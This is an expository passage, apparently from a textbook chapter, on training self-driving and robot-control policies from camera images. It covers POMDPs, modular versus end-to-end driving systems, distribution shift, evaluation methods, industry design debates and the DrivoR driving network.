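# Learning to drive and to control robots from camera images

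## States, camera images and policies

A self-driving car or a robot arm has to repeatedly turn sensor readings into movements as its surroundings change. Engineers have traditionally split this job between programs that describe the surroundings as a list of variables, such as the positions and speeds of nearby objects, and programs that compute a movement from that list. Learning to act from camera images means training a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers fitted to data, to do part or all of this job. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, trace the idea to 1988, when a simple network called ALVINN produced steering commands from a camera and a laser range finder. In robotics, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, trained a network that maps a robot's camera image and joint readings directly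 to motor torques.

A car approaches a junction without traffic lights. A delivery van standing at the kerb just before the crossing hides all but a pedestrian's head and one shoulder from the car's camera. The car can keep its speed, ease off or brake. The right choice depends on where the pedestrian is, how fast they are moving, and whether they mean to cross before the car has passed.

### State and observation

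The state is everything about the world at one moment that affects what happens next or what should be done. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the exact condition, called the Markov property: once the present state and the action are known, information about earlier states does not improve the prediction of the next state or the reward. The pedestrian's position alone does not meet this condition, because a person standing at the kerb and a person running through the same spot will be in different places a second later. The state therefore has to include speed as well.

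Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) model a small version of a very similar scene in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*. Their state contains six numbers for the car (position, velocity and acceleration in two dimensions) and the size and position of the object that blocks the view. For the pedestrian, it contains a yes-or-no variable for whether anyone is there, six numbers for motion, and some behavior parameters, such as how close the car gets before the person starts to walk. The state therefore includes the pedestrian's intention as well as position, although no sensor measures intention.

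An observation is what the sensors deliver at one moment, here mostly a camera image. A large observation can still lack part of the state. In the robot tasks of Levine and colleagues, the state took 14 to 32 numbers, for joint angles, object positions and the like, while one observation took about 200,000, nearly all from the camera. Even so, the observation did not contain the full state, and the network had to infer the positions of objects from the pixels. Similarly, much of the image of the junction shows paintwork and asphalt, but the pedestrian's feet are hidden behind the van.

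### The decision process in symbols

Researchers model this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each time step *t*, the world is in a state sₜ that the car's computer cannot observe directly. The sensors provide an observation oₜ, the computer selects an action aₜ, a reward rₜ scores that action in that state, and the world moves to state sₜ₊₁.

| Symbol | Name | At the junction |
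|---|---|---|
| s | State | Position and speed of the car; place and size of the van; position, speed and intention of the pedestrian; grip of the road |
| a | Action | Steering, throttle and brake for the next fraction of a second |
| o | Observation | The camera image, with a head and a shoulder beside the van, and the speedometer reading |
| r | Reward | A small gain for progress along the route, a small loss for harsh braking, a very large loss for hitting the pedestrian |

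Two probability functions connect the symbols:

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) and P(oₜ | sₜ)

The transition function, P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), gives the chance of each next state. It covers the physics of braking and what the pedestrian may do. The observation function, P(oₜ | sₜ), gives the chance of each possible image in a given state, so it covers the camera's optics, the van in the line of sight and sensor noise. Nobody can write down either function in full for a real street. Levine and colleagues assume that neither is known in general.

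The aim is to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that discounting is equivalent to adding up undiscounted rewards over a run that has probability 1 − γ of ending at each step. Choosing the values of r requires a judgment about what good driving is. Reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error, uses r directly. Behavior cloning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions, does not use r, but the expert's driving also reflects a judgment of this kind.

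Because rewards add up over time, an action can be worthwhile for the information it brings. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, describe a vehicle at an unsignalled intersection that slows down to find out what pedestrians and other drivers intend, and may get through sooner as a result. Easing off before the van likewise gives the camera another second or two in which more of the pedestrian may come into view, and it also shortens the stopping distance.

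### Policy and encoder

A policy is the function that turns observations into actions. The usual notation is π(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o. The state does not appear in it. How the car behaves in a given state follows indirectly, by averaging over all the images that the state can produce. Levine and colleagues write this as an integral; as a sum it is

π(a | s) = Σₒ π(a | o) P(o | s)

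A car, a van and a pedestrian can be in the same positions on a bright morning and on a grey one, while nearly every pixel of the camera image differs. The formula does not guarantee the same action for both images, so the policy has to learn to treat them alike during training.

Most networks of this kind have two stages. An encoder turns the image into a shorter list of numbers, called its features or representation, and the remaining layers compute the action from the features. In the robot network of Levine and colleagues, the image layers reduce the picture to the positions of a set of points. The network combines these positions with the robot's joint readings and passes them through three further layers, which output the torques. The later layers receive only the features from the encoder, so if it produces the same features for a shoulder beside the van as for the van's wing mirror,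 they cannot recover the difference from that image.

### Why one image is not a state

The picture of the junction doesn't show what is behind the van, how fast anything is moving, or what the pedestrian intends to do. Each of these needs to be handled somewhat differently.

Speed is the easiest missing information to recover. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) illustrates the problem with the video game Pong, where a single screen shows the ball's position but not its direction. The standard game-playing network of the time took the last four screens as input, which is enough to work out the motion. Hausknecht and Stone instead used a recurrent network, which receives one screen at a time and carries forward a set of numbers that can serve as a memory.

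A policy needs a longer memory to handle occlusion than to estimate motion. Two frames a tenth of a second apart show how far a pedestrian's head has moved, but a stack of four frames doesn't show someone who walked behind a van ten seconds ago. A policy with no memory is even more limited. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building that acts only on its latest observation, so it does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same.

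Intention does not appear in any frame, however many the network receives. *Learning When to Drive in Intersections* (2019) accordingly places the intentions of other drivers in the unobserved part of the state. What earlier frames can do is change the odds. The theoretical ideal is a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible state and which Bayes' rule revises after each action and observation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability that the pedestrian means to cross starts at 0.5. In the next frame the head has moved toward the road. If people who are about to cross move like this in 60% of frames, and people who are waiting do so in 20%, the new probability is

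(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75

A second frame of the same kind raises it to 0.9, which is still short of certainty. Kaelbling and colleagues note that once the belief is computed correctly, the full record of past actions and observations adds nothing about the present state.

The revision is also easy to get wrong when the view is blocked. If the pedestrian is completely hidden, a program that tracks a possible pedestrian may predict that the person has by now stepped out from behind the van. The camera shows nobody, so the program lowers the probability that anyone is there, although the person may have stayed put. Chen, Huang and Chen deal with this by moving the hypothetical pedestrian back to the starting place for as long as that place remains out of view.

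A learned policy with a memory may come to do something similar without explicit probabilities, but it works from the same incomplete evidence. Learning from pixels spares engineers from choosing the variables, but it does not remove partial observability, because parts of the state are still missing from the image.

### Separate modules or one network

One way to drive from camera images is to use a modular system, which is a chain of separate programs. A detector finds road users in the image and puts a box around each one, a predictor estimates where the boxes will move, a planner chooses a path that keeps clear of them, and a controller converts that path into steering and braking. Each program passes its result to the next through an interface, a format that engineers fixed beforehand, such as a list of boxes with positions and speeds.

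This arrangement lets engineers test each module on its own task. After a near miss, they can check whether the detector failed to find the pedestrian or the planner chose a bad path around a correctly detected one. But problems tend to arise at the interface between the modules, which *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes as brittle. Training may improve a detector on measures that have little to do with planning, and the planner may receive a summary that omits information the sensors captured. Suppose the detector gives the half-hidden shape at the junction a 40% chance of being a person, but the interface passes on only boxes above 50%. The planner then receives a list with no pedestrian in it, without the uncertainty estimate that should have made it slow the car.

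An end-to-end system trains the whole path from image to action together. Chen, Wu and colleagues define it as a fully differentiable program that takes raw sensor data and produces a plan, control commands or both. "Differentiable" means that the training procedure can calculate how a small change in any internal number would alter the final driving error, so it can adjust the layers that process the image along with those that select the action. The stages pass features to each other instead of boxes, and a faint sign of a person can affect the braking without first exceeding a threshold. The drawback is that an engineer cannot simply look up the pedestrian among the features, because nobody decided in advance what they represent. Chen, Wu and colleagues add that such systems lack the precise mathematical safety guarantees of traditional rule-based approaches.

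Many real systems lie between these two designs. Guan and colleagues observe that "end-to-end" has become an overloaded term, since many influential systems called end-to-end keep structured intermediate stages, such as a view of the scene from above, a grid of occupied space or a final safety filter. They count these systems as end-to-end because the stages are coupled around the final driving behavior. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls the more structured forms "modular end-to-end", and *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) treats hybrids as a separate class. Systems also differ in what they output. Some networks produce steering and throttle commands, while others produce waypoints, the positions the car should pass through, and leave steering and throttle to a conventional controller. A design's name is therefore a poor guide to how it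 works. It is more informative to know what passes from perception to planning and whether training can use driving errors to correct perception.

### Relevant factors, irrelevant factors and distribution shift

A factor in a scene is task-relevant if it should affect the action, like the pedestrian's distance from the kerb, and task-irrelevant if it should not, like the lettering on the van. The image can be written as o = g(s, n), where s is the state and n is everything visible that has no bearing on the task. A good policy gives the same action for g(s, n) and g(s, n′), for any n and n′. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) calls s content and n style, and counts the visual background as style.

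The details a driving policy should ignore are not always obvious. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) treats clouds, weather and time of day as details that an encoder for highway driving should discard. On an actual road, however, rain lengthens the braking distance and darkness hides pedestrians, so both are reasons to slow down. A policy should take rain and darkness into account but ignore how they change the colors of the image.

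Something can also be relevant to a task without being under the agent's control. *CF-JEPA* (2026) divides the state into parts the agent can and cannot control, and assumes that visual distractors fall in the uncontrollable part. That may suit tasks in which everything important responds to the agent. At the junction, the pedestrian's decision matters more than anything else in view, but it is largely outside the car's control.

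A policy may come to rely on an irrelevant factor as a shortcut if that factor accompanied the right action throughout training. The shortcut works on similar data but can fail under distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. Sometimes the same states produce different images. Chen, Wu and colleagues list changes in weather, daylight and sensor, and the move from a simulator to the real world. Sometimes the states themselves change, as when a car trained in a suburb drives in a city center where vans block the view at every other crossing. A new place usually brings both kinds of change.

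The policy's own mistakes can also cause a shift. If the car brakes slightly late, it gets closer to the crossing at a higher speed than any expert in the recordings did, and the next image may be unlike anything in the training data. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small deviation from the lane center can build up in this way until the car leaves the drivable area.

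### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Whether a test can detect such a build-up depends on where the next image comes from. In an open-loop test, the network receives a recorded image, predicts an action or a path, and is scored on how close it comes to what the human driver did. The next image comes from the same recording, regardless of the prediction. If the network would have braked late at the junction, the next image still shows the view of a driver who braked in time, so braking late does not affect later images. Chen, Wu and colleagues mention another weakness. When a driver could reasonably merge now or a moment later, the score penalizes whichever choice is not in the recording. The method is attractive because it needs no simulator and uses real traffic and real images.

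In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions determine what it receives next. If it brakes late, the next image shows the car closer to the crossing, and the policy either recovers or fails. The test can take place on a road, which is expensive and risky, or in a simulator, where the results may not carry over to real streets. *DriveE2E* (2025) combines simulation with recorded traffic. The simulator generates new images as the car moves, while the other road users follow tracks recorded in real traffic. The pedestrian at the junction would therefore walk realistically, but would not stop for a car that failed to brake.

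A closed-loop run in the town where a policy was trained can expose the drift caused by the policy's own errors, but it does not show how the policy would drive in another town. The NoCrash benchmark, which runs in the driving simulator CARLA, combines closed-loop driving with new surroundings. As Chen, Wu and colleagues describe it, the policy is trained in one simulated town under particular weather conditions and tested in a different town under a different set of weather conditions.

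## Why the state cannot be listed by hand

A modular driving system passes its planner a much smaller list of variables in place of the full state. The case for learning from images depends partly on how much the list leaves out and whether engineers could fix this by adding more variables.

### What an engineered state contains

Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance systems, defines perception in *Are We on the Edge of a ChatGPT Moment for Autonomous Driving* as a factual description of reality, including where the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians are. Engineers typically represent each road user as a box with a class, such as "van" or "pedestrian", three numbers for its position, three for its size, one for its heading and two for its velocity. They represent lanes as rows of points, and traffic lights by their color and a link to the lanes they control. A map adds speed limits,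 stop lines and crossings. At ten entries per road user, fifty road users take up 500 entries.

The list is shorter for a robot arm at a table. An arm with seven joints has seven joint angles, seven joint speeds, and one number for how far its gripper is open. Each rigid object adds three numbers for position and three for orientation, so five blocks on the table bring the total to 45.

Suppose it has rained heavily at the junction from the previous section. The delivery van is pulling away from the kerb with its rear doors open and a washing machine near the edge of its floor. Water covers the lane beyond the crossing. A man in a fluorescent jacket stands at the kerb and holds up one palm toward the car.

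| In the scene | Entry in the list | Missing from the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Van with open doors and a washing machine | Van; position, size, heading; 3 m/s | The machine may fall out as the van speeds up |
| Man with a raised palm | Pedestrian; position, size; 0 m/s | He wants the car to stop |
| Water across the lane | Lane; center line and width; no objects in it | How deep the water is and what lies under it |
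| The junction | Crossing and right of way, from the map | The man may be directing traffic, which changes who goes first |

The entries in the middle column are all correct, but they describe only a moving van, a standing pedestrian and an empty lane. A planner that receives only these entries would reasonably drive on.

An engineer who has seen this scene could add a field for hand signals, another for standing water and another for loose loads. Whether these additions could ever be enough depends on three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that there are too many possible situations to describe. The second is that no finite list contains everything that may matter. The third is that a program has to estimate every listed variable from sensor data and will make mistakes.

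### Size

Forty yes-or-no facts about a street can combine in 2⁴⁰ ways, or about 10¹², so nobody could write down a separate action for each combination. The list of facts, however, has only forty entries. Adding another fact doubles the number of combinations but adds only one entry to the list.

The planner doesn't need a table of all the combinations either. A single rule, such as keeping out of any space that a pedestrian may be about to enter, covers a huge number of them. Predictions can be compact too. If the next value of each of the 40 facts depends on only three of the present facts, an engineer needs 40 × 2³ = 320 probabilities per action to describe how the whole street changes. Real traffic has more dependencies than this, but the example shows that a large number of situations does not by itself make the street impossible to describe.

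Size is a much bigger problem for camera images. In the talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, roughly estimates that seven five-megapixel cameras running at a fairly high frame rate produce about two billion tokens (units of network input) in thirty seconds. The network has to turn these into about two tokens of output, one for steering and one for acceleration. He calls this "extremely challenging" because the network must find the actual reasons for an action among so many possible correlations. A list of a few hundred variables is far smaller, so size is, if anything, an argument for using a list.

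### Open-endedness

The claim about open-endedness is easier to test if it is stated exactly. Let φ(s) be the list of variables that engineers extract from the state s. The list is sufficient for driving if any two states with the same list also call for the same action:

φ(s) = φ(s′) implies that the best action in s is also the best action in s′

The man at the kerb violates this condition because the list is the same whether his palm is raised or his hands are in his pockets, but the right action differs. Adding a field for hand signals fixes this case, but the longer list may still fail to distinguish some other pair of states that require different actions. The claim is that such pairs will keep turning up for any list of meaningful variables that people choose beforehand. This is a generalization from experience rather than a theorem, and the evidence for it is a growing collection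 of scenes that somebody's list did not cover.

Developers have supplied many of these scenes. Alex Kendall, chief executive of Wayve, which sells driving software to carmakers, describes one in Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. A road worker was rolling out something like a carpet at a pedestrian crossing but did not want to step out, and the car had to decide whether it could pass without yielding. Elluswamy shows a Tesla waiting for the last of several chickens to cross a road, and another reversing and driving around geese sitting in a puddle. A box labeled "bird" with a speed near zero could describe both the slow chicken and the geese. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the driverless taxi operator Waymo, gives the example of a burning vehicle. The lanes beside it may be clear, but the car should probably turn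 around or take another route.

The companies chose these examples themselves, so the examples are not evidence of how often a learned system handles such scenes correctly. But they show that much of the missing information is about what people and animals are about to do, or what a situation means. More precise geometry would not supply it.

Engineers can partly solve this problem by using categories general enough to cover any solid object. An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into cells and marks which cells are filled, whatever fills them. If the washing machine falls into the road, the grid will mark the cells it fills, even though no engineer thought of washing machines. But the grid doesn't show a puddle, because the space above it is empty, and it barely distinguishes a raised palm from a lowered one, because both fill almost the same cells.

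Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, offer a more ambitious answer on behalf of Mobileye. They accept that driving is an open-world problem with unbounded variation, but they maintain that its rare scenes are "enumerable" with the right tools. Their tool, Meteor, uses a vision-language model, which processes images together with text, to look through a network's failures and propose a common cause in words. One such proposal is that the network misses people whose legs or head are out of view, much like the pedestrian behind the van. Meteor then retrieves or generates similar scenes and checks whether the network does significantly worse on them than on average. If it does, training concentrates on those scenes. The objective is

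min over θ, max over s, of E[loss of the network θ on variations of scenario s]

Training tries to reduce the average error on whichever kind of scene is currently the worst. This could make repairing known weaknesses much faster, but it does not give engineers a complete list of the kinds of scene that matter. Meteor names a kind only after it has found a failure, and the procedure does not show that it has found every kind. The scenarios also serve to organize the training data, and a planner does not receive them as variables on the road.

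Open-endedness makes things difficult for learned policies too. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua analyze how slowly a network learns a rare scene, such as a flooded intersection. If the scene makes up a fraction p of the training examples, the useful signal after T training steps is proportional to pT. Meanwhile, the common scenes keep disturbing the network, because several actions are correct in them and each recording contains only one. This disturbance grows like √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the input. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore about p√(Td), and the network needs roughly

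T ≈ 1/(d p²)

steps to learn the scene. A scene that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as long. When there are very many rare scenes, the error may fall only as T^(−0.1), and reducing it a hundredfold would take 10²⁰ times as much data.

The exponent comes from a theoretical derivation, not from measurements of a driving system. The derivation uses a network with a single hidden layer and artificial data in which 90% of the examples are of one common type with a randomly chosen label. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write that the analysis does not rule out end-to-end learning. Developers can also raise p by selecting what they train on. In an earlier talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Elluswamy describes software triggers that pick out unusual events from Tesla customers' driving.

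Neither a list of factors nor a training set will ever be complete. A planner that works from a list never receives a factor that nobody anticipated, whereas a network that works from camera images receives any factor visible in them, though it may not have learned to respond to it.

### Estimation

A variable on the list is useful only if a program can work out its value. Small errors in position can become large errors in speed. Suppose a detector locates the van to within 0.2 m in each of two images taken 0.1 s apart. If the errors are in opposite directions, the calculated movement can be wrong by up to 0.4 m and the speed by up to 4 m/s, which is more than the van's actual speed. Averaging over more images reduces this error, but the program then takes longer to detect that the van has started to brake.

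A longer list is also more likely to contain an error. If thirty entries are each correct 99% of the time and their errors are independent, all thirty are correct only about 74% of the time. Most of these errors are harmless, such as misjudging the width of a parked car on the far side of the road. But a planner that receives only the finished values cannot check the entry that does matter against the image.

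The sensors provide hardly any evidence about some variables. A camera records the surface of the water beyond the crossing but not its depth, and adding a "depth" field to the list does not provide that information. Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, partly because each sensor fails in different conditions. The system still has to infer the grip of the road and the man's intentions.

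Perception cannot easily pass its uncertainty on to planning. In the 2025 talk, Elluswamy calls the interface between them ill-defined and says that it can lose critical information. For example, a long dark shape ahead at dusk might be equally likely to be one lorry or two vans with a gap between them. If the interface attaches a probability to each box, the planner receives three boxes at 50% each, but not the information that the two vans come together or that the lorry rules them out. Engineers could transmit whole interpretations of the scene instead, but ten ambiguous shapes with two readings each already give 1,024 interpretations. In 2026, Elluswamy concedes that such probability distributions are technically possible but doubts that they work well in practice.

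An end-to-end network faces the same uncertainty and has no better view of the water, but it has to resolve only what the action depends on. If slowing down is right whether the shape is a lorry or two vans, the network doesn't need to distinguish between them. Removing estimation errors would not solve everything, since a planner that gets exact object positions from a simulator can still fail when the scene changes.

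### Cloth, liquids, food and cables

The state of a soft object is hard to measure even when engineers know exactly which variables they want. Six numbers give the position and orientation of a rigid block, but a towel also changes shape, and a simulator that represents it as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs 7,500 coordinates. When a real towel lies crumpled on a table, its folds hide most of those points from the camera. A small error in locating the edge of a layer may cause the gripper to pick up two layers instead of one.

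A cable is easier to describe, as a chain of short segments, but which strand lies on top at each crossing can matter more than the cable's position. At a crossing, the two strands may differ in height by only a few millimeters. If a program gets their order wrong at a single crossing, the robot may pull a knot tight while trying to untangle the cable.

Liquids don't have a fixed number of parts, because a stream breaks into drops and the drops merge again. Cutting a tomato turns one object into several, so a list of the state would need new entries in the middle of the task. The force needed to cut it depends on its ripeness, which a camera can judge only roughly from the skin.

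Robots can often manage with much less than a full description of the state. The positions of the four corners may be enough to fold a flat towel, and the water level may be enough to fill a glass. These short descriptions work as long as the task goes roughly as planned. If the towel slides into a heap with two corners hidden inside it, the corner positions are of little use.

### Brooks's argument against representations

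Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a more basic objection in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991). His example is a puzzle in which a hungry person can reach some bananas by standing on a chair. Researchers gave their planning programs a few symbolic facts, such as that a person can stand on a chair, instead of a photograph of the room. Real chairs come in many shapes, and some have wheels or a loose leg, but the researchers had already decided which of these details to leave out. Brooks argued that choosing the relevant facts is the hard part of the problem, so researchers who supply those facts have already done most of the work for the program.

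He also thought that researchers understood human intelligence too poorly to divide it into the right components. He proposed dividing a robot's control system by activity instead. Each layer connected the sensors to the motors and produced a complete behavior on its own. In one robot, the lowest layer used sonar to keep away from obstacles, the next made the robot wander about, and a third sent it toward distant places. The layers ran in parallel and shared no central model of the room. Brooks reports that robots built this way operated without supervision in ordinary offices.

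The argument about the bananas also applies to the junction. An engineer who describes a pedestrian as a box with a speed has ruled out hand signals, perhaps without noticing. Brooks's robots are weaker evidence for doing without internal descriptions altogether. A robot can avoid a wall using only the current sonar reading, but driving past parked vans also takes memory. Brooks and his colleagues also designed the robots' layers by hand, so they too had to anticipate what each layer should respond to. Learning from images spares engineers these choices, but the network's features are still a kind of internal description.

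### What structured descriptions are good for

An explicit list lets engineers make calculations that are hard to make from a network's features. For example, if the van is 30 m ahead and the car is closing on it at 10 m/s, they will touch in three seconds unless something changes. This calculation needs only a distance and a speed, and an engineer can test it separately from any network. In an investor presentation, Mobileye lists time-to-contact and RSS, its formal rules for safe driving, among the analytic calculations.

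Waymo describes a system whose main model uses learned features but also explicitly outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Engineers can still train the model end to end. Waymo uses the explicit outputs to check planned paths while the car is driving. They also make simulation more efficient, because engineers can alter a compact description of a street and generate matching camera and lidar data from it. The outputs also help to score the driving, since a program must locate a cyclist to penalize the car for passing too close.

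Mobileye describes the tradeoff in using such structure as one between bias and variance. Bias is the error that arises because a system cannot reflect "the full richness of reality", and variance is the error that arises when a system fits its training examples too closely and fails on new ones. A fixed interface increases bias but reduces variance. The van's entry in the table leaves out the washing machine, which adds bias. But the entry is the same for a red van and a white one, which reduces variance because a planner that receives it cannot learn to depend on the paint.

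### What the developers argue

Tesla used to have an explicit modular system, which Elluswamy acknowledges was much easier to debug. He says Tesla abandoned it because information was lost at the interface and because human preferences are hard to put into code. For example, a car should normally stay out of the oncoming lane, but if that lane is visibly empty and a huge puddle covers its own, driving around the puddle is better. The puddle could be added to the list, but even with a perfect list, someone would still have to specify how bad it is to drive through water compared with crossing the center line.

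At Wayve, Kendall rejects hand-engineered interfaces because a car encounters something new on every drive, so it has to generalize. He considers it naive to expect engineers to trace a complex machine's decision to a single line of code. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he also warns that systems combining rules with an end-to-end network often "get the worst of both worlds". But he says developers cannot just add more data and hope that hallucinations, a network's confident errors, will disappear, and that the architecture has to support a case for its safety.

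Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) shares some of this distrust of hand-made categories. Waymo now prefers a few large models to many specialized ones, so that data determines what is relevant instead of "brittle human priors". When a police officer gives hand signals at a collision, a vision-language model supplies hints about what the scene means. But Waymo does not let a single network go from pixels to steering because, it argues, engineers would struggle to understand the network's failures. A separate onboard layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who is in charge of Waymo's onboard software, gives another reason for not relying on a single network: even the best models hallucinate, and a car cannot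 start over when they do.

Mobileye keeps the most explicit division of the four. Its *Compound AI* (2025) assigns sensing, planning and acting to separate models, and its *What Are Some Common Misconceptions in the AV Industry* argues that end-to-end decisions are hard to interpret, validate or modify. Even so, the company is adding a layer that goes beyond open lanes and trajectories. Schwiger's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* quotes the chief executive, Amnon Shashua, as saying that driving is "not just a geometric perception problem".

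The designs are more similar than the slogans suggest. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo now trains its driving model end to end, as Tesla does. Tesla's network can also output objects, traffic lights, road boundaries and explanations in words, which help engineers find out why an action was wrong. The companies still differ in how much authority these outputs have. At Waymo, a separate check can overrule the proposed path, whereas Elluswamy says that only the control actions ultimately matter in a Tesla and everything else is auxiliary. An auxiliary output can also mislead an engineer, because a network may correctly report a pedestrian and still compute its steering from other features.

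These companies are all promoting their own products. Their fleets also differ in sensors, maps and operating areas, so comparing their safety records would not isolate the effect of the interface. But none of them argues that boxes, lanes and signals capture everything a driver has to consider, and the scenes they describe make it very unlikely that any hand-written list could. A partial list is still useful for the jobs it can do. For example, a time-to-contact check can keep the car from hitting the van, even though the list has no entry for the man's raised palm.

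## Learning to act from demonstrations

Behavior cloning needs neither a list of variables nor a reward, only recordings of what an expert did in response to each image.

### One training step

Suppose a human driver approaches the junction at 10 m/s, notices the shoulder beside the van and brakes gently, at 2 m/s². The car's computer stores the camera image from that moment and the positions the car goes on to reach. At half-second intervals, it is 4.75, 9, 12.75 and 16 m further along the road. These four waypoints are the expert action for that image, and training uses them as follows:

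1. The encoder turns the image into features.
2. The planner, which consists of the layers after the encoder, computes a trajectory from the features and usually from the car's speed as well. Early in training it might predict that the car will simply keep its speed and reach 5, 10, 15 and 20 m.
3. A loss function measures how far the prediction is from the expert's trajectory. Adding up the absolute differences gives 0.25 + 1 + 2.25 + 4 = 7.5.
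4. The training procedure calculates how a small change in each weight (adjustable number) of the network would alter the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.

Over a whole set of recordings, the quantity to minimize is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(π_θ(oᵢ), aᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, N is the number of recorded examples, oᵢ is the observation in example i and aᵢ is what the expert did. π_θ(oᵢ) is the network's prediction, and ℓ is the distance between prediction and expert action, such as the 7.5 above. The weight update in step 4 is

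θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where ∇L(θ) lists the effect of each weight on the loss, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice, each update uses a small batch of examples. The update changes the encoder as well as the planner.

The formula has no term for the pedestrian. The network learns that an image like this one goes with braking, but nothing in the loss indicates why. The loss also depends only on the size of an error, so stopping a meter too far back adds as much to it as stopping a meter too far forward.

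Some driving systems predict steering and throttle instead of waypoints. Chen and colleagues note that separate predictions at each step can make the motion jerky, and that the network adapts to one vehicle's dynamics, which makes it harder to transfer to another vehicle. In their survey, they found no clear difference in performance between the two kinds of output.

### From ALVINN to UniAD

Nearly three decades after ALVINN learned to steer along a road, NVIDIA built DAVE-2 (2016), a much larger network that also turned camera images into steering commands. NVIDIA's engineers mounted extra cameras to the left and right of center, and labeled the images from these cameras with the steering that would bring the car back to the middle of the lane. The training data therefore included views that drivers never see if they stay in the middle.

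Both networks mainly learned to follow a lane. City driving also requires a car to respond to other road users. To handle this, UniAD (2023) combines the stages of a modular system in one network that detects and tracks road users, maps the lanes, predicts motion and plans a path. The stages are trained together to improve the plan. Kirby, Boulch and colleagues argue that such designs still depend heavily on their submodules, which makes them hard to deploy. The submodules also need labeled boxes and lanes for training. Many later systems drop these stages and predict the trajectory directly from sensor data.

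### DrivoR, a current driving network

One of these systems is DrivoR, which Kirby, Boulch and colleagues built almost entirely from transformers (*Driving on Registers*, 2026). A transformer splits its input into pieces, represents each piece as a list of numbers called a token, and updates each token using information from the others. Later work such as *RiSE-Drive* (2026) uses DrivoR as its baseline planner.

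DrivoR receives images from four cameras, which face forward, front left, front right and back. An image transformer cuts each image into patches, which produces about 16,000 tokens across the four cameras. Comparing many possible trajectories with that many tokens would be slow, so Kirby and colleagues add 16 extra tokens per camera, called registers, that do not belong to any patch. The registers gather information from the patches as the image passes through the transformer. At the end, DrivoR keeps only these 64 registers.

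The compression barely lowers DrivoR's score on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. The benchmark's main score, PDMS, runs from 0 to 100 and combines safety, road keeping, progress and comfort. In the group's validation tests, DrivoR scored 90.0 with 64 tokens and 90.2 with all 16,000. The registers for the front camera respond to different things, such as the traffic light, the vehicle ahead and the edges of the road, although nobody labeled these for the encoder. Most registers for the back camera are nearly identical.

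A trajectory decoder then proposes 64 possible paths. It starts from 64 learned lists of numbers, adds the ego status (the car's own motion and its navigation command), and combines them with the camera tokens. Each path is a series of future positions and headings. The loss for this decoder is

L_traj = minᵢ ‖τᵢ − τ̂‖₁

where τᵢ is the i-th proposed path, τ̂ is the path the human drove, and ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. Because of the minimum, training corrects only the closest proposal and leaves the other 63 free to cover different choices.

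This matters when more than one action is reasonable. Suppose the driver stops before the crossing in half of the recordings of similar junctions and goes through ahead of the pedestrian in the other half. A network that outputs a single path and is trained to minimize the squared error will learn the average of the two, which may leave the car standing on the crossing. DrivoR scored 80.1 with one proposal and 90.0 with 64, and using 128 brought no further gain.

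A separate scoring decoder looks at each finished path together with the camera tokens and predicts six sub-scores, for matters such as collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. During training, an oracle, a program that knows the recorded movements of the other road users, supplies the correct values. The scoring loss is

L_score = Σ_c λ_c Σᵢ BCE(predicted sub-score c of τᵢ, oracle's sub-score c of τᵢ)

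BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is small when the predicted probability matches the oracle's value and grows steeply when a confident prediction is wrong. The weights λ_c set how much each sub-score counts. The full loss is L_traj + L_score. On the road there is no oracle, so DrivoR combines its own predicted sub-scores and selects the path with the highest total. Engineers can make it more cautious without retraining by changing how much each sub-score counts toward that total.

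Kirby and colleagues found that proposing paths and scoring them require different information. The proposals rely on the front camera even for a left turn, while the scorer also uses the side or rear view, depending on the path. A version with a single decoder for both tasks scored 84.7.

DrivoR is only partly a behavior-cloning system, because its proposals imitate human drivers but it chooses among them using a score that people designed. The benchmark uses the same score. On the NAVSIM test set, DrivoR reached 93.7, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers and 83.4 for UniAD. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) reports that DrivoR still scored 72.9 with the camera input removed. Each test covers only four seconds from a recorded starting point, so errors have little time to build up.

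### How a vision-language-action model controls a robot

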